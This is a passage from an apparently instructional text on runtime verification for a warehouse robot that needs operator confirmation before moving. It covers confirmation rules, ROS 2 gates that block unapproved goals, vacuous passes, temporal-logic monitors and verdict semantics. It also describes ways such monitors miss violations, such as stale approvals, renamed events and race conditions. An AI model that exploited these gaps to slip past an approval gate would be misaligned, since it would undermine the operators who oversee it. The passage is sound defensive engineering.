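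Checking for a timely answer fixes the problem with denials, but it still tests only whether an answer arrives. If none arrives, the operator may have been away, or the interface (the screen, the buttons and the software that carries the messages) may have lost the request or the answer. The missing event alone doesn't show which happened. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that every monitored condition specify the required response, its deadline and who is responsible for resolving the event. In this case, the designer might decide that the robot drops the request after 10 seconds and a supervisor receives a message.

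The third trace contains a stale approval. The operator confirmed the first trip with the pallet, and the robot made a second trip without a new confirmation. Earlier confirmation accepts this trace because the first confirmation permits every later trip. The two response readings reject it, but only because nobody answered the second request. Both would have accepted the trace if the operator had confirmed that request 2 seconds after the robot moved.

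Recent confirmation catches the stale approval only because the confirmation was 12 seconds old at the second execution. With D set to 60 seconds, the trace would pass. Recent confirmation does catch a case that single-use confirmation misses, in which the operator confirms, the robot waits 20 minutes with a jammed wheel, and then it drives off. Single-use confirmation would allow this because the confirmation is unused and unrevoked, but the aisle may have filled with people during the wait.

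Single-use confirmation gives the right result on every trace except the last. That trace has the same fault as the earlier example of the pallet and the drum of solvent, and single-use confirmation misses it because its machine doesn't read the letters. Matching confirmation catches this mix-up but misses the stale approval and the revocation.

Running both monitors side by side, and raising an alarm when either finds a violation, catches all four bad traces in the table but misses this one: *request A, confirm A, execute A, request B, confirm B, execute A*. Nobody approved the second execution of A, but it passes both monitors. It uses up the confirmation of B, which satisfies single-use confirmation, and the operator confirmed A earlier, which satisfies matching confirmation. The pair also raises a false alarm on *request A, confirm A, request B, execute A*, because the request for B cancels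 the confirmation of A.

The solution is to run a separate copy of the single-use machine for every action and to send each copy only the events that concern its action. The copy for A then catches the repeated execution in the first trace and accepts the second.

The designer also has to decide what makes two actions the same. If the identifier is only "carry pallet 7", the robot can ask to take the pallet through an empty aisle, receive the confirmation, and then choose a route past people, and the events will still match. The identifier should therefore cover everything the operator's decision depended on, such as the route and the speed.

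Even with a correct rule, a monitor can attribute a fault to the wrong component if it records events in the wrong place. Suppose the operator presses the button, the robot receives the confirmation and starts to move, and the message reaches the monitor's log 0.1 seconds later. The log then shows *request, execute, confirm*, although the robot waited for confirmation. To test the robot, the monitor should record the confirmation when it reaches the robot. Testing the interface also requires recording the button press.

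### Exceptions to the rule

Hospitals have a similar rule. In *Considering the Exceptional*, Phan, Avrunin and Clarke discuss the property that after a physician orders a blood transfusion, staff must confirm that a signed consent form exists before they infuse a unit of blood. Their tool, PROPEL, prompts the person writing the property to specify whether each infusion needs its own confirmation (single-use confirmation) or an earlier one is enough (earlier confirmation).

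When Phan and colleagues checked descriptions of medical processes, their properties were most often wrong because they had forgotten an exception. For example, they had written that staff must resume an interrupted transfusion, which is wrong if the physician cancels the order. Eventual confirmation has a similar flaw, because it leaves out denials. Phan and colleagues found their errors when they tried to verify the process descriptions, not when they reviewed the properties with medical experts. This is a good reason to try a rule on concrete traces before relying on it.

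The grounds for an exception should also be established before the action it permits. Staff may infuse blood without consent if the patient is unconscious and the physician decides that the transfusion is necessary. But they break the rule if they start the infusion before discovering that the patient is unconscious. Similarly, if a robot is allowed to move out of the way of a falling load without asking, the exception should require that the robot detected the falling load before it moved.

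Phan and colleagues extended PROPEL with questions about exceptions and could then write all the properties that had failed for this reason. They already knew the exceptions, so this doesn't show that the questions would have led anyone to think of the exceptions earlier.

### Requests and acceptances in ROS 2

ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots, has a built-in protocol for requests of this kind, called an action. A client program sends a goal, such as driving to a certain point, to a server program, which accepts or rejects it. If the server accepts, it can publish feedback while it works, and the client can request the result or ask the server to cancel. This order of events resembles *request, confirm, execute*, and a cancellation resembles a revocation, although a program rather than a person accepts the goal. Each goal has a unique identifier, so two requests for the same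 movement remain distinct.

In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) built a gate for this protocol by extending ROSMonitoring, a program that intercepts ROS messages and sends each one to a separate checker, the oracle, for a verdict. ROS 2 spreads the messages of an action over five channels, so the monitor uses the identifiers to group the messages by goal. It also keeps a table of the goals the server has accepted.

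When a request violates a rule, the monitor blocks it from reaching the server and sends the client a rejection, because the client would otherwise keep waiting for an answer. This enforces a precedence property, that no goal starts without permission, and preserves a response property, that every request gets an answer.

If the monitor detects a violation only after the server has accepted the goal, a rejection isn't enough. The client would treat the goal as rejected while the server carried on with it. The monitor therefore also sends the server a cancel request, but by then the robot may have started to move.

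Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the gate on a simulated robot with a wheeled base, an arm and a gripper. Separate programs control the base and the arm, and neither has complete information about what the other is doing. Three rules coordinate the two programs. The robot may start to drive only if its arm is in one of two safe poses. While the robot is driving, the gate rejects requests to start a new arm movement or open the gripper.

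In one scenario, the robot received a request to unfold its arm during a five-metre drive. In another, it was carrying a box and received a request to open its gripper after two metres. Without the monitor, the arm moved in the first scenario and the robot dropped the box in the second. With the monitor, the gate rejected both requests and the robot kept driving.

Both drives began with the arm in a safe pose, so the experiment did not test whether the gate rejects a drive when the arm is in an unsafe one. The three rules also appear to leave a gap. Suppose the arm receives a request to unfold and, an instant later, the base receives a request to drive. The rules allow both requests, because the robot isn't driving when the first arrives and the arm is still folded when the second arrives. The arm can then unfold while the robot drives. A further rule could close the gap by rejecting a drive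 while an arm movement is in progress.

The gate also takes time. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured this using short calculations as goals and an oracle that approved everything, so the figures cover message handling but not the checking of a real property. At the median, runs took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it, a high ratio because the calculations themselves took very little time. The median time added per goal, across all its messages, was 5.45 ms for the shortest calculations and 16.8 ms for the longest.

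A robot moving at 2 m/s covers about 3 cm in 16.8 ms, which is little compared with its stopping distance of 3 m. But goals that run at the same time may delay each other, because all the messages share one connection to the oracle. The benchmark ran its goals one after another, so it didn't measure this delay.

### Rules that hold because nothing happened

The trace *request, deny* passes readings 3 to 6 because the robot executes nothing. Researchers call this vacuous satisfaction, which occurs when the stimulus of a response property never happens. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) observes that on a trace without requests, one can replace the required response with any other condition and the rule still holds. For example, on a night without requests, the rule that the operator answers every request within 10 seconds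 holds, but so does the rule that the operator ignores every request.

In model checking, a vacuous pass often indicates a problem. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues' finding that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, refers to studies in which the people doing the verification did not consider every vacuous pass a problem.

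A vacuous pass on a single run is weaker evidence of a fault than a vacuous pass on a model. A model covers every run that the design allows, so it is suspicious if none of them contains a request. One night without requests is not suspicious, but a month without them in a busy warehouse probably is, and a monitor that reports only "no violations" would not show it.

A common cause could be a renamed event. If a software update renames "execute" to "start_motion" and nobody updates the monitor, the monitor sees no executions, and readings 3 to 6 hold whatever the robot does. The monitor can expose this problem by reporting how often each rule applied. A report of no violations in 412 executions is useful evidence, but a count of 0 executions is a reason to inspect the instrumentation. The count also helps in testing, because a test run without any executions can't show whether the robot waits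 for confirmation.

Scopes and exceptions can cause the same problem. A broken aisle sensor can disable a rule that applies only while somebody is in the aisle, just as a frozen altimeter can disable the stall speed check. Phan and colleagues raise the possibility that every run of a process satisfies a property only because an exception occurred, and think the people checking it would want to know. *Bounded Loops* (2026) says that model checkers can detect vacuity largely automatically, but that nothing equivalent exists for the handwritten gates around AI agents, so the fault recurs there unnoticed.

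### What a logged confirmation leaves open

Even under the strictest reading, the event "confirm" counts as the operator's approval. The log records that the interface registered a confirmation, but not whether the operator read the request, understood it or looked at the aisle. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload among the ways monitoring can fail, and a confirmation rule can add to that overload because each request takes the operator's attention.

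A monitor can check a few necessary conditions for an informed decision. It can compare the text on the screen with the action the robot is about to execute, and it can check that the request was visible before the operator pressed the button. If the confirmation came 0.2 seconds after the request appeared, the operator can hardly have read it. A minimum delay would rule out such cases, but an inattentive operator can wait 3 seconds and press the button without reading the request.

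The company could test whether operators pay attention by occasionally sending them requests they should deny, with the robot disconnected, and counting how many they approve. This would measure how operators decide in general, but it would not show whether a particular confirmation in the log was informed.

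## Temporal logic for the order of events

The state machine for single-use confirmation needs a table of transitions, and a reader has to follow several paths through the table to find out what the machine permits. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express almost the same rule in one line, from which a program can generate the monitor. An LTL formula combines atomic propositions, such as *confirm* and *execute*, with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with temporal operators, which refer to other moments of the run. "Linear" means that a formula describes a single sequence of events, not a tree of possible futures.

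Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed a temporal logic for proving programs correct. The classical approach was to judge a program by the result it had computed when it halted. This doesn't suit an operating system, which should keep running and responding to requests. Pnueli's logic had two temporal operators, "always" and "eventually", which are enough to state that the system eventually grants every request: always (request → eventually grant). He left out operators for the past because he found the future ones adequate for his proofs.

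### Operators for the future and the past

Later versions of the logic added "next" and "until", and matching operators for the past. In the table, i is a position in the trace, and the first event has position 1.

| Formula | Holds at position i exactly when | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| next p | p holds at i + 1 | p is true at the next event |
| always p | p holds at every j ≥ i | p is true now and at every later event |
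| eventually p | p holds at some j ≥ i | p is true now or at some later event |
| p until q | q holds at some j ≥ i, and p holds at every k with i ≤ k < j | q comes true, and p is true at every event before that |
| previous p | i > 1 and p holds at i − 1 | p was true at the event just before |
| once p | p holds at some j ≤ i | p is true now or was true earlier |
| p since q | q holds at some j ≤ i, and p holds at every k with j < k ≤ i | q has been true, and p has been true at every event after that |

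A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 1. Many papers use G or □ for "always" and F or ◇ for "eventually".

"Until" requires q to happen. The formula "¬execute until confirm" is therefore false if the operator never confirms, even if the robot never moves. "Weak until" drops this requirement. "Since" has a weak version too, which also holds if p has been true from the start and q has never happened.

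The past operators add no new properties, because every property they can express also has a formula with future operators only. But the future formula can be much harder to read. Havelund and Roşu (2003), in *Efficient monitoring of safety properties*, take the property that a request comes before every response. With a past operator it is

always (response → once request)

With future operators only, it becomes

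¬(¬request until (response ∧ ¬request))

This means that every response in the trace has a request at or before it. Havelund and Roşu also cite a proof that past-time formulas can be exponentially shorter than their future-time equivalents.

### The single-use rule as a formula

Of the readings of the confirmation rule, single-use confirmation makes the most use of the past operators:

always (execute → previous (¬(request ∨ revoke ∨ execute) since confirm))

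The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The part "request ∨ revoke ∨ execute" lists the events that end an approval. Adding "¬" in front and "since confirm" behind gives the condition that the operator has confirmed and none of these events has happened since, so the latest event of the four kinds was a confirmation. With the weak version of "since", the condition would also hold if none of the four had ever happened, so the robot could make its first trip without asking anyone.

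The inner "execute" makes the approval single-use. Without it, the trace *request, confirm, execute, execute* would pass, because nothing after the confirmation would end the approval. If a new request comes between the two executions, the inner "execute" makes no difference, because the request already ends the approval.

"Previous" makes the monitor evaluate the condition at the event just before the execution. Otherwise, the monitor would evaluate it at the execution itself, where the inner "execute" makes it false, and every execution would be a violation. The approval must therefore come before the robot moves, and it expires once the robot has moved.

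The outer "execute →" limits the rule to executions, so any trace without an execution satisfies the formula. "Always" applies the rule to every execution in the run.

This formula gives the same verdicts as the state machine on all six test traces, but the two are not equivalent. The trace *confirm, execute* satisfies the formula, whereas the state machine rejects it because the operator confirmed when no request was open. The formula also ignores *deny*, so an operator who first confirms and then presses "deny" has not withdrawn the approval. An exact translation has to define an open request first:

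open = ¬(deny ∨ revoke ∨ execute) since request

always (execute → previous (¬(request ∨ deny ∨ revoke ∨ execute) since (confirm ∧ previous open)))

The short version is good enough if the interface shows the confirm button only while a request is open and logs every change of mind as *revoke*.

### Monitoring the formula with one bit

To evaluate "since" from its definition, a monitor would have to search the whole trace at every event. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, avoid the search. They wrote their algorithm for PathExplorer, a tool for monitoring programs at NASA's Ames Research Center. It relies on the fact that "p since q" holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and "p since q" held at the previous event. If s is the truth value of "p since q", with 1 for true and 0 for false, then

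s(now) = q ∨ (p ∧ s(before))

The other past operators have similar equations. For "once p", for example, it is s(now) = p ∨ s(before). The algorithm takes a formula and writes a monitor for it, which works as follows:

1. Before the run, the generator lists all the parts of the formula, down to the atomic propositions, so that every part comes before the smaller parts inside it.
2. At each event, the monitor goes through the list backwards, from the smallest parts to the whole formula. It computes each value from the current event, the values of the smaller parts, and the values stored at the previous event.
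3. If the value of the whole formula is 0, the monitor reports a violation.
4. The monitor replaces the stored values with the new ones and waits for the next event.

The generator leaves out the outer "always", because the monitor checks the rest of the formula at every event anyway. In the single-use rule, q is *confirm*, and p is true when the event is not a request, a revocation or an execution. Here is the monitor's work on a trace with a stale approval:

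| Event | p | q | s(before) | s(now) | Verdict on the execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| confirm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| execute | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Passes |
| request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| execute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Violation |

With "previous", the monitor reads s(before) rather than s(now). At the first execution, s(before) is 1, so the execution passes. That same event sets s to 0, so s(before) is 0 at the second execution.

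Each event takes time proportional to m, the number of parts in the formula, so n events take time proportional to n·m. The memory doesn't grow with the trace. The simplest version of the monitor stores every part's value for both the current and the previous event, which takes 22 bits for the 11 parts of the single-use formula. Havelund and Roşu reduce this to one bit per temporal operator, since only those operators use stored values. In the single-use formula, "previous" and "since" need the same stored value, so one bit is enough. The exact translation needs two bits, one for an open request and one for an approval.

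The logical operations take almost no time on a modern processor. Havelund and Roşu expect evaluating the atomic propositions to take most of the time, so they rearrange the generated code to evaluate fewer of them. This matters when a proposition is slow to evaluate, for example when a language model has to decide whether the operator's typed reply counts as *confirm*.

#### The first event

The first event has no previous one, and authors differ on what "previous p" should mean there. In the table of operators, it is false. Havelund and Roşu give it the current value of p, as if the system had been in the same state before the monitor started. They argue that monitoring can begin at any moment, and that making every proposition false before the start would contradict pairs such as "gate up" and "gate down", one of which is always true. Bartocci and colleagues also describe a "weak previous",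 which is true at the first event whatever p is. Under that definition, a robot complies with the confirmation rule if its move is the first event in the trace. Making "previous p" false at the first event is the safest choice for a gate, but the monitor loses any unused confirmation when it restarts, so the operator has to confirm again.

#### States and simultaneous events

The formula assumes that *execute* is a momentary event. If the trace instead records the robot's state ten times a second, a proposition such as "the robot is driving" stays true for the whole trip. The monitor would accept the first sample and report a violation at the second, because the first has already used up the confirmation. Havelund and Roşu provide an operator for this, "start p", which is true only when p has just changed from false to true:

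start p = p ∧ ¬previous p

Replacing *execute* with "start driving" in both places fixes the rule.

A different problem arises if the trace format allows several events at one position. Suppose that *confirm* and *revoke* arrive together. Since q is true, s becomes 1, and the monitor ignores the revocation. Another of Havelund and Roşu's operators, the interval [p, q), avoids this. It is true if p has happened and q has not happened since, including at the moment of p itself. The rule becomes

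always (execute → previous [confirm, request ∨ revoke ∨ execute))

and the monitor updates its bit with s(now) = ¬(request ∨ revoke ∨ execute) ∧ (confirm ∨ s(before)). If both events arrive together, the revocation now wins.

### Monitoring formulas about the future

A monitor can't always decide a formula with future operators at the current event, so it has to keep track of what must still happen in the rest of the run for the formula to hold. Roşu and Havelund describe two ways to do this in *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*.

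One is to rewrite the formula after every event. The new formula states what the remaining events must satisfy. If p′ and q′ are what remains of p and q after the current event, the rules are:

- next p becomes p
- always p becomes p′ ∧ always p
- eventually p becomes p′ ∨ eventually p
- p until q becomes q′ ∨ (p′ ∧ (p until q))

An atomic proposition becomes true or false, depending on whether the event makes it true. Take the following formula, which is weaker than the single-use rule because it restricts the robot only between a request and the next confirmation:

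R = always (request → (¬execute until confirm))

After *request*, the formula becomes (¬execute until confirm) ∧ R, so the monitor now has an extra obligation to check. If *confirm* comes next, the obligation is met and the formula returns to R. If *execute* comes instead, the whole formula becomes false, and the monitor reports the violation at that event. If the run ends straight after the request, Roşu and Havelund treat the last event as if it repeated forever. The confirmation then never comes, and the formula is false. R would therefore also reject a run in which the operator denied the request, unless the author replaces "until" with "weak until". (Other approaches give an inconclusive verdict while the run continues.)

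NASA researchers used rewriting to test the controller of an experimental planetary rover, K9. Their tool generated plans for the rover and formulas that each plan's execution had to satisfy, such as "always (start(a) → eventually succeed(a))" for an action a. "Eventually" is practical in such a test because the run ends, and the monitor can then give a verdict.

The rewritten formula can grow to need space proportional to 2^m, where m is the size of the original formula. Roşu and Havelund prove that no method that reads the trace forwards can avoid exponential growth for every formula. Their proof uses a property that requires the code word at the end of the trace to have appeared earlier. Any word could come at the end, so the monitor has to store the set of all the words so far. For 20-bit words, this takes 2²⁰ bits, about a million, although the length of the formula grows only with the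 square of the word length.

They consider this limit mostly theoretical, because the formulas in their experiments rarely grew to more than twice their original size. Checking 100 million events against a traffic-light rule of the same form as R took about 1,500 seconds on a PC of the time. Storing and reusing the result of each rewriting step reduced this to 185 seconds. However, the trace repeated the same ten events 10 million times, so the program could reuse its results almost every time. A more varied trace with a longer formula would probably benefit less.

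Rewriting can also detect a violation late. Suppose a specification contains both "next next confirm" and "next next ¬confirm". No trace can satisfy both, but each event removes only one "next", so the rewritten formula becomes false only after the second event. To detect the contradiction immediately, the monitor would have to check after every event whether any continuation can still satisfy the formula, which generally takes a lot of computation.

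The other way is to do this work before the run, with a program that compiles the formula into an automaton, or state machine. Each state corresponds to a formula that rewriting could produce, and the program merges states whose formulas are equivalent. At each event the monitor only moves from one state to the next, and it reaches the state "false" as soon as a violation is certain. The monitor doesn't need a rewriting program, which helps on a small embedded computer. The automaton can be generated on a faster machine, but this can take time and space that are doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so Roşu and Havelund recommend the method for short formulas.

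Offline monitoring can also avoid this growth. Roşu and Havelund evaluate a future-time formula by reading the stored trace backwards. "Until" then works like "since", and the monitor needs only two bits for each part of the formula. A gate can't use this method because it must decide during the run, and the method starts from the run's end.

### Regular expressions and state machines

Engineers can also write a rule about order directly as a regular expression or a state machine. For a trace with one event at each position, this regular expression describes violations of the short single-use formula:

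(start of trace | request | revoke | execute) other* execute

Here "other" is any event except the four in the rule. If the pattern matches the end of the trace so far, the robot has just moved without a valid confirmation. Roşu and Havelund think regular expressions are a good candidate for specifications because programmers already know them from scripting languages. But if the language also allows "not" in front of a pattern, each nested "not" can make the automaton exponentially larger.

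Bartocci and colleagues distinguish executable specifications, such as state machines, from declarative ones, such as temporal formulas. A monitor can run a state machine almost as it stands, whereas a formula usually needs a generator. But formulas are easier to combine. To let the robot move out of the way of a falling load without asking, the author of the single-use rule can add an alternative after the arrow:

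always (execute → (approved ∨ previous (¬load_clear since load_falling)))

where "approved" stands for the original condition. In the state machine, every state would have to split in two, one for when a load is falling and one for when it isn't.

Translating between these notations easily introduces mistakes. Bartocci and colleagues write the sequence green, yellow, red as a state machine, a regular expression and a temporal formula. The formula requires that yellow come immediately after green, red after yellow, and green after red. It doesn't require that the trace begin with green, so it accepts *yellow, red, green*, which the regular expression rejects. Adding "green ∧" at the front removes this difference.

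State machines can also express properties that LTL cannot. For example, to reduce the operator's workload, the company might require a fresh confirmation only for every second trip. A state machine can tell odd trips from even ones with one extra bit that it flips at each execution. No LTL formula can express this rule, with past or future operators. The equation for "since" gives an intuition for why past operators can't. It sets the bit to 1 when q is true, sets it to 0 when p and q are both false, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. To flip the bit, p or q would have to depend on the bit's previous value, but a formula can't contain itself.

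Regular expressions can express the rule because they can repeat a block of two trips. An engineer who prefers LTL can have another component count the trips and supply the proposition "this trip is even-numbered". The verdict then depends on that component, as with the confirmation flag.

LTL also treats each event as a symbol that carries no data, so the single-use formula still needs a separate copy of the monitor for each action. LTL has no clock, so it can't express the requirement that a confirmation be less than 10 seconds old.

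### Why past-time formulas suit gates

A gate has to allow or block a movement at the moment the robot requests it. In a formula of the form "always (execute → P)", where P contains only past operators, everything that P depends on has already happened. For the single-use rule, the gate reads one bit, which the monitor computed at the previous event, and no later event can change the answer. If the rule were "always (execute → eventually report)", the gate could not decide, because the robot would send its report, if at all, after the decision.

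Some future-time formulas also work in a gate. R becomes false exactly when the robot tries to move without confirmation, so a gate that evaluates R on the requested movement can block it in time. But someone has to show that a future-time formula works for each formula and monitoring method separately, whereas the past-time form always works.

*On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) shows that the safety properties are exactly the properties of the form "always P", if P can be any condition on the trace so far. But P may need a more expressive language than past-time LTL. The rule about every second trip is a safety property that a gate can enforce with a state machine.

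Havelund and Roşu describe a similar use for monitors inserted directly into a program's code. When the program violates a formula, the inserted code throws an exception, which interrupts normal execution so that the program can recover or avoid the unwanted behaviour. They had not yet automated this for past-time formulas.

In a gate, *execute* means an attempt to move rather than a movement. Blocked attempts don't affect the single-use rule, because the gate blocks only when s is 0, and an attempt leaves s at 0. But if the gate allows a movement and the motors then fail to start, the attempt has still used up the confirmation, and the operator must confirm again.

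The gate must also finish handling one event before it accepts the next. Otherwise a revocation could arrive after the gate has read the bit but before it releases the command, and the robot would move without a valid approval. The single-use rule cannot stop a robot that is already driving when the operator revokes the confirmation. Stopping it requires a separate response property with a deadline.

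## What a monitor can decide before the run is over

The formula "always (request → eventually confirm)" is true or false of a whole run, which temporal logic normally treats as infinite, but a monitor has read only the beginning. If the trace so far is *request*, the operator may confirm a second later or never, so the trace doesn't determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define the verdict by considering every way in which the trace could continue:

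- The verdict is "violated" if no continuation satisfies the formula.
- It is "satisfied" if every continuation does.
- It is "inconclusive" if some continuations do and others don't.

A trace with the verdict "violated" is a bad prefix. Its counterpart, a good prefix, is a finite trace that satisfies the property however it continues. Neither verdict can change later, because extending a good or bad prefix always gives another prefix of the same kind.

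Bauer and colleagues think a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading. Their example is the rule that a program must not start a parallel task before it finishes initialising. Until the program does either, "satisfied" would be premature because the program can still break the rule, and "violated" would be a false alarm.

### Building the monitor

A rule for the robot has the same form:

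¬execute until confirm

Bauer and colleagues generate the monitor in six steps. With one event at each position, they work as follows:

1. Take the formula and its negation. The negation is true of a run in which the robot executes before any confirmation, and also of a run in which the operator never confirms.
2. Translate each of them into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts those on which it can visit an "accepting" state infinitely often. The formula's automaton starts in "waiting" and moves to "done" at a confirmation, but has no move for an execution in "waiting". The negation's automaton also starts in "waiting". It moves to "broken" at an execution and has no move for a confirmation in "waiting". The accepting states are "done" in the formula's automaton and both states in the negation's.
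3. For every state, check whether the automaton could accept some infinite trace from there. In this example, all four states pass.
4. Turn both automata into machines that read finite traces and accept any trace that ends in a state that passed. The formula's machine now accepts a trace exactly when some continuation satisfies the formula, and the negation's machine accepts it exactly when some continuation violates the formula.
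5. Make both machines deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one state. Where a move was missing, add one to a dead state.
6. Combine the two machines into one, assign a verdict to each combined state, and merge states that behave identically.

The finished monitor has three states, one for each verdict:

| Trace so far | Can the run still satisfy the formula? | Can it still violate the formula? | Verdict |
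|---|---|---|---|
| request | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| request, confirm | Yes | No | Satisfied |
| request, execute | No | Yes | Violated |

Because of step 3, the monitor reaches its verdict at the earliest possible event. It refutes the contradictory pair "next next confirm" and "next next ¬confirm" before the first event, while rewriting needs two events to do so.

Bauer and colleagues tested the construction on 97 usable LTL formulas from the survey behind Dwyer and colleagues' patterns. For the 54 formulas that could ever get a verdict, the monitor's number of states was in the same range as the formula's length, far below the doubly exponential worst case.

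After *request, confirm*, the monitor's verdict is permanently "satisfied", so it accepts every later execution. Because it checks the "earlier confirmation" reading, it misses stale approvals. A monitor for the single-use rule never reports "satisfied", because the robot could still break the rule on its next trip.

### Which verdicts a property allows

In a co-safety property, every run that satisfies the property has a good prefix, a finite initial sequence of events that guarantees satisfaction however the run continues. In a safety property, every run that violates the property has a bad prefix, which guarantees violation in the same way.

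| Property | "Satisfied" is possible | "Violated" is possible | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| always p | Never | When p is first false | Safety |
| eventually p | When p is first true | Never | Co-safety |
| next p | At the second event | At the second event | Both |
| ¬execute until confirm | At a confirmation before any execution | At an execution before any confirmation | Co-safety |
| Every request is eventually confirmed | Never | Never | Neither |
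| Every request is answered within T | Never | When T has passed without an answer | Safety |

The rule with "until" isn't a safety property, although a monitor can detect some violations of it. If the robot never moves and the operator never confirms, the run violates the rule but has no bad prefix. The construction produces the same monitor for "until" and "weak until" because they differ only on such runs, where the verdict stays inconclusive forever.

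Adding a deadline turns a requirement that no monitor can check into a safety property. Suppose the operator has 10 seconds to answer a request that arrives at 12:00:00. If no answer has come by 12:00:10, no later event can meet the deadline, so the trace is a bad prefix. The monitor needs a clock to detect this, since a missed deadline may produce no event.

The rule with a deadline is stricter than the original wish. An operator who answers after 11 seconds violates it, even if the delay did no harm. Setting T to one year would also make the rule a safety property, but the verdict would come too late to be useful. The designer should therefore base T on how long the robot can wait before the delay causes a problem.

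### Properties that never get a verdict

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an ugly prefix if neither it nor any finite extension gets a conclusive verdict. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

The formula "always eventually *a*", where *a* means that the robot reports its position, requires infinitely many reports. After any finite trace, the robot could keep reporting forever, which would satisfy the formula, or never report again, which would violate it. Even the empty trace is therefore ugly, and the monitor consists of a single state with the verdict "inconclusive". Eventual confirmation has the same problem, because after any finite trace the operator could confirm every request from then on or leave the next one open forever.

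Of the 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues tested, 43 produced such a monitor. Much of this result is probably because response was the most common pattern in the survey, and a response property without a deadline is of this kind. The formulas were written for model checking, where a missing deadline does not cause this difficulty.

Other properties lose all hope of a verdict only after certain events. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, give an example that translates to the robot as follows:

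(manual ∧ eventually park) ∨ (automatic ∧ always eventually report)

If the run starts in neither mode, it violates the formula at once. If it starts in manual mode only, it satisfies the formula when the robot parks. But if it starts in automatic mode only, the monitor can never reach a verdict. This last case makes the formula non-monitorable, but a tool that rejected the formula for this reason would also lose the verdicts in the first two cases.

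Ciccone and colleagues keep those verdicts by monitoring two approximations of the formula. The first is the strictest safety property that the formula implies, here that the run starts in manual or automatic mode. The monitor reports "violated" when this property is certain to fail. The second is the loosest co-safety property that implies the formula, here that the run starts in manual mode and the robot eventually parks. The monitor reports "satisfied" when this property is certain to hold. Once the safety property is certain to hold and the co-safety property is certain to fail, the monitor reports "give up" and can stop. In tests on more than 100,000 random formulas, checking took a constant 0.001 ms or so per event, but the time to generate a monitor grew exponentially with the formula's size.

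### Different meanings of "monitorable"

The definition of monitorability by ugly prefixes comes from Pnueli and Zaks. Ciccone and colleagues contrast it with a stricter definition by Aceto and colleagues, in which a property is completely monitorable if it is both safety and co-safety, and partially monitorable if it is one of the two.

The choice of definition affects what an engineer may conclude when the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose a specification combines the single-use rule with "always eventually report". It has no ugly prefix, because at any moment the robot could still move without approval and trigger the verdict "violated". The specification is therefore monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition. But if the robot stops reporting and never moves without approval, the monitor never reaches a verdict. The specification is therefore neither safety nor co-safety, and Aceto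 and colleagues' definition excludes it.

If a monitor checks a safety property, a run that never gets the verdict "violated" satisfies it, but under the combined specification such a run may violate half of what the engineer wrote. Bauer and colleagues use another formula to make the same point and refute the popular belief that only safety properties are suitable for monitoring. An engineer can avoid the confusion by monitoring the two parts separately, which immediately shows that the rule about reports needs a deadline.

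### Presumably true and presumably false

An inconclusive verdict doesn't show whether a request is currently waiting. RV-LTL, a four-valued semantics also by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, splits this verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". When the three-valued verdict is inconclusive, the monitor evaluates the formula as if the run had just ended, as *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) explains. "Eventually p" then requires that p has already come true, "always p" requires p only up to the last event, and "next p" is false at the last event because no next event exists.

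If the property is that every request is eventually confirmed, the verdict is "presumably false" after *request* and "presumably true" after *request, confirm*. It returns to "presumably false" at the next request. This works well as an indicator light for open requests. An alarm based on this verdict would sound at every request until the operator confirmed it. The obvious fix is to delay the alarm, but that again sets a deadline.

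Tian advises against RV-LTL and calls its division between "presumably true" and "presumably false" "quite arbitrary". A run can violate the formula after a verdict of "presumably true", and Tian sees no evidence that this is rare. Formulas that are equivalent on infinite runs can also get different verdicts, so an engineer who simplifies a formula could change what the monitor displays. For example, "always eventually report" and "always next eventually report" both require infinitely many reports, but on a trace that ends with a report, the first gets "presumably true" and the second gets "presumably false".

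### Robust linear temporal logic

A drone that wobbles for a minute in the wind and then flies steadily violates "always stable" just as much as one that never flies steadily. Robust linear temporal logic (rLTL) distinguishes them by replacing true and false with five values, each written as four bits. Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, adapted it to monitoring. For "always stable", the bits have these meanings:

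| Bit | The bit is 1 if the run satisfies | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always stable | The drone is never unstable |
| 2 | eventually always stable | From some moment on, it stays stable |
| 3 | always eventually stable | It is stable again and again, without end |
| 4 | eventually stable | It is stable at least once |

A wobbly take-off followed by endless steady flight has the value 0111. During the run, the monitor reports each bit as 0, 1 or "?". Its output is ???? before the first observation, 0??? during the wobble, and 0??1 once the drone is stable. An ordinary monitor would report "violated" at the first wobble and keep that verdict even after the drone stabilized.

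The output then stays at 0??1 forever, because bits 2 and 3 depend on the infinite future. If the wobble returns an hour later, the monitor doesn't show it. A pilot who wants to know whether the drone is stable now should look at the predicate "stable" itself.

Mascle and colleagues repeated the test on the 97 formulas and found all of them monitorable under rLTL, including the 43 that never get a verdict under LTL. For 76 formulas, the rLTL monitor also had more distinct outputs than the LTL monitor. But the standard is lower, because a formula counts as monitorable under rLTL if, after any finite trace, the monitor has decided at least one of the four bits or still could. For "always eventually report", bit 4 becomes 1 at the first report, which establishes only that the robot reported once, and the monitor never decides the other three bits.

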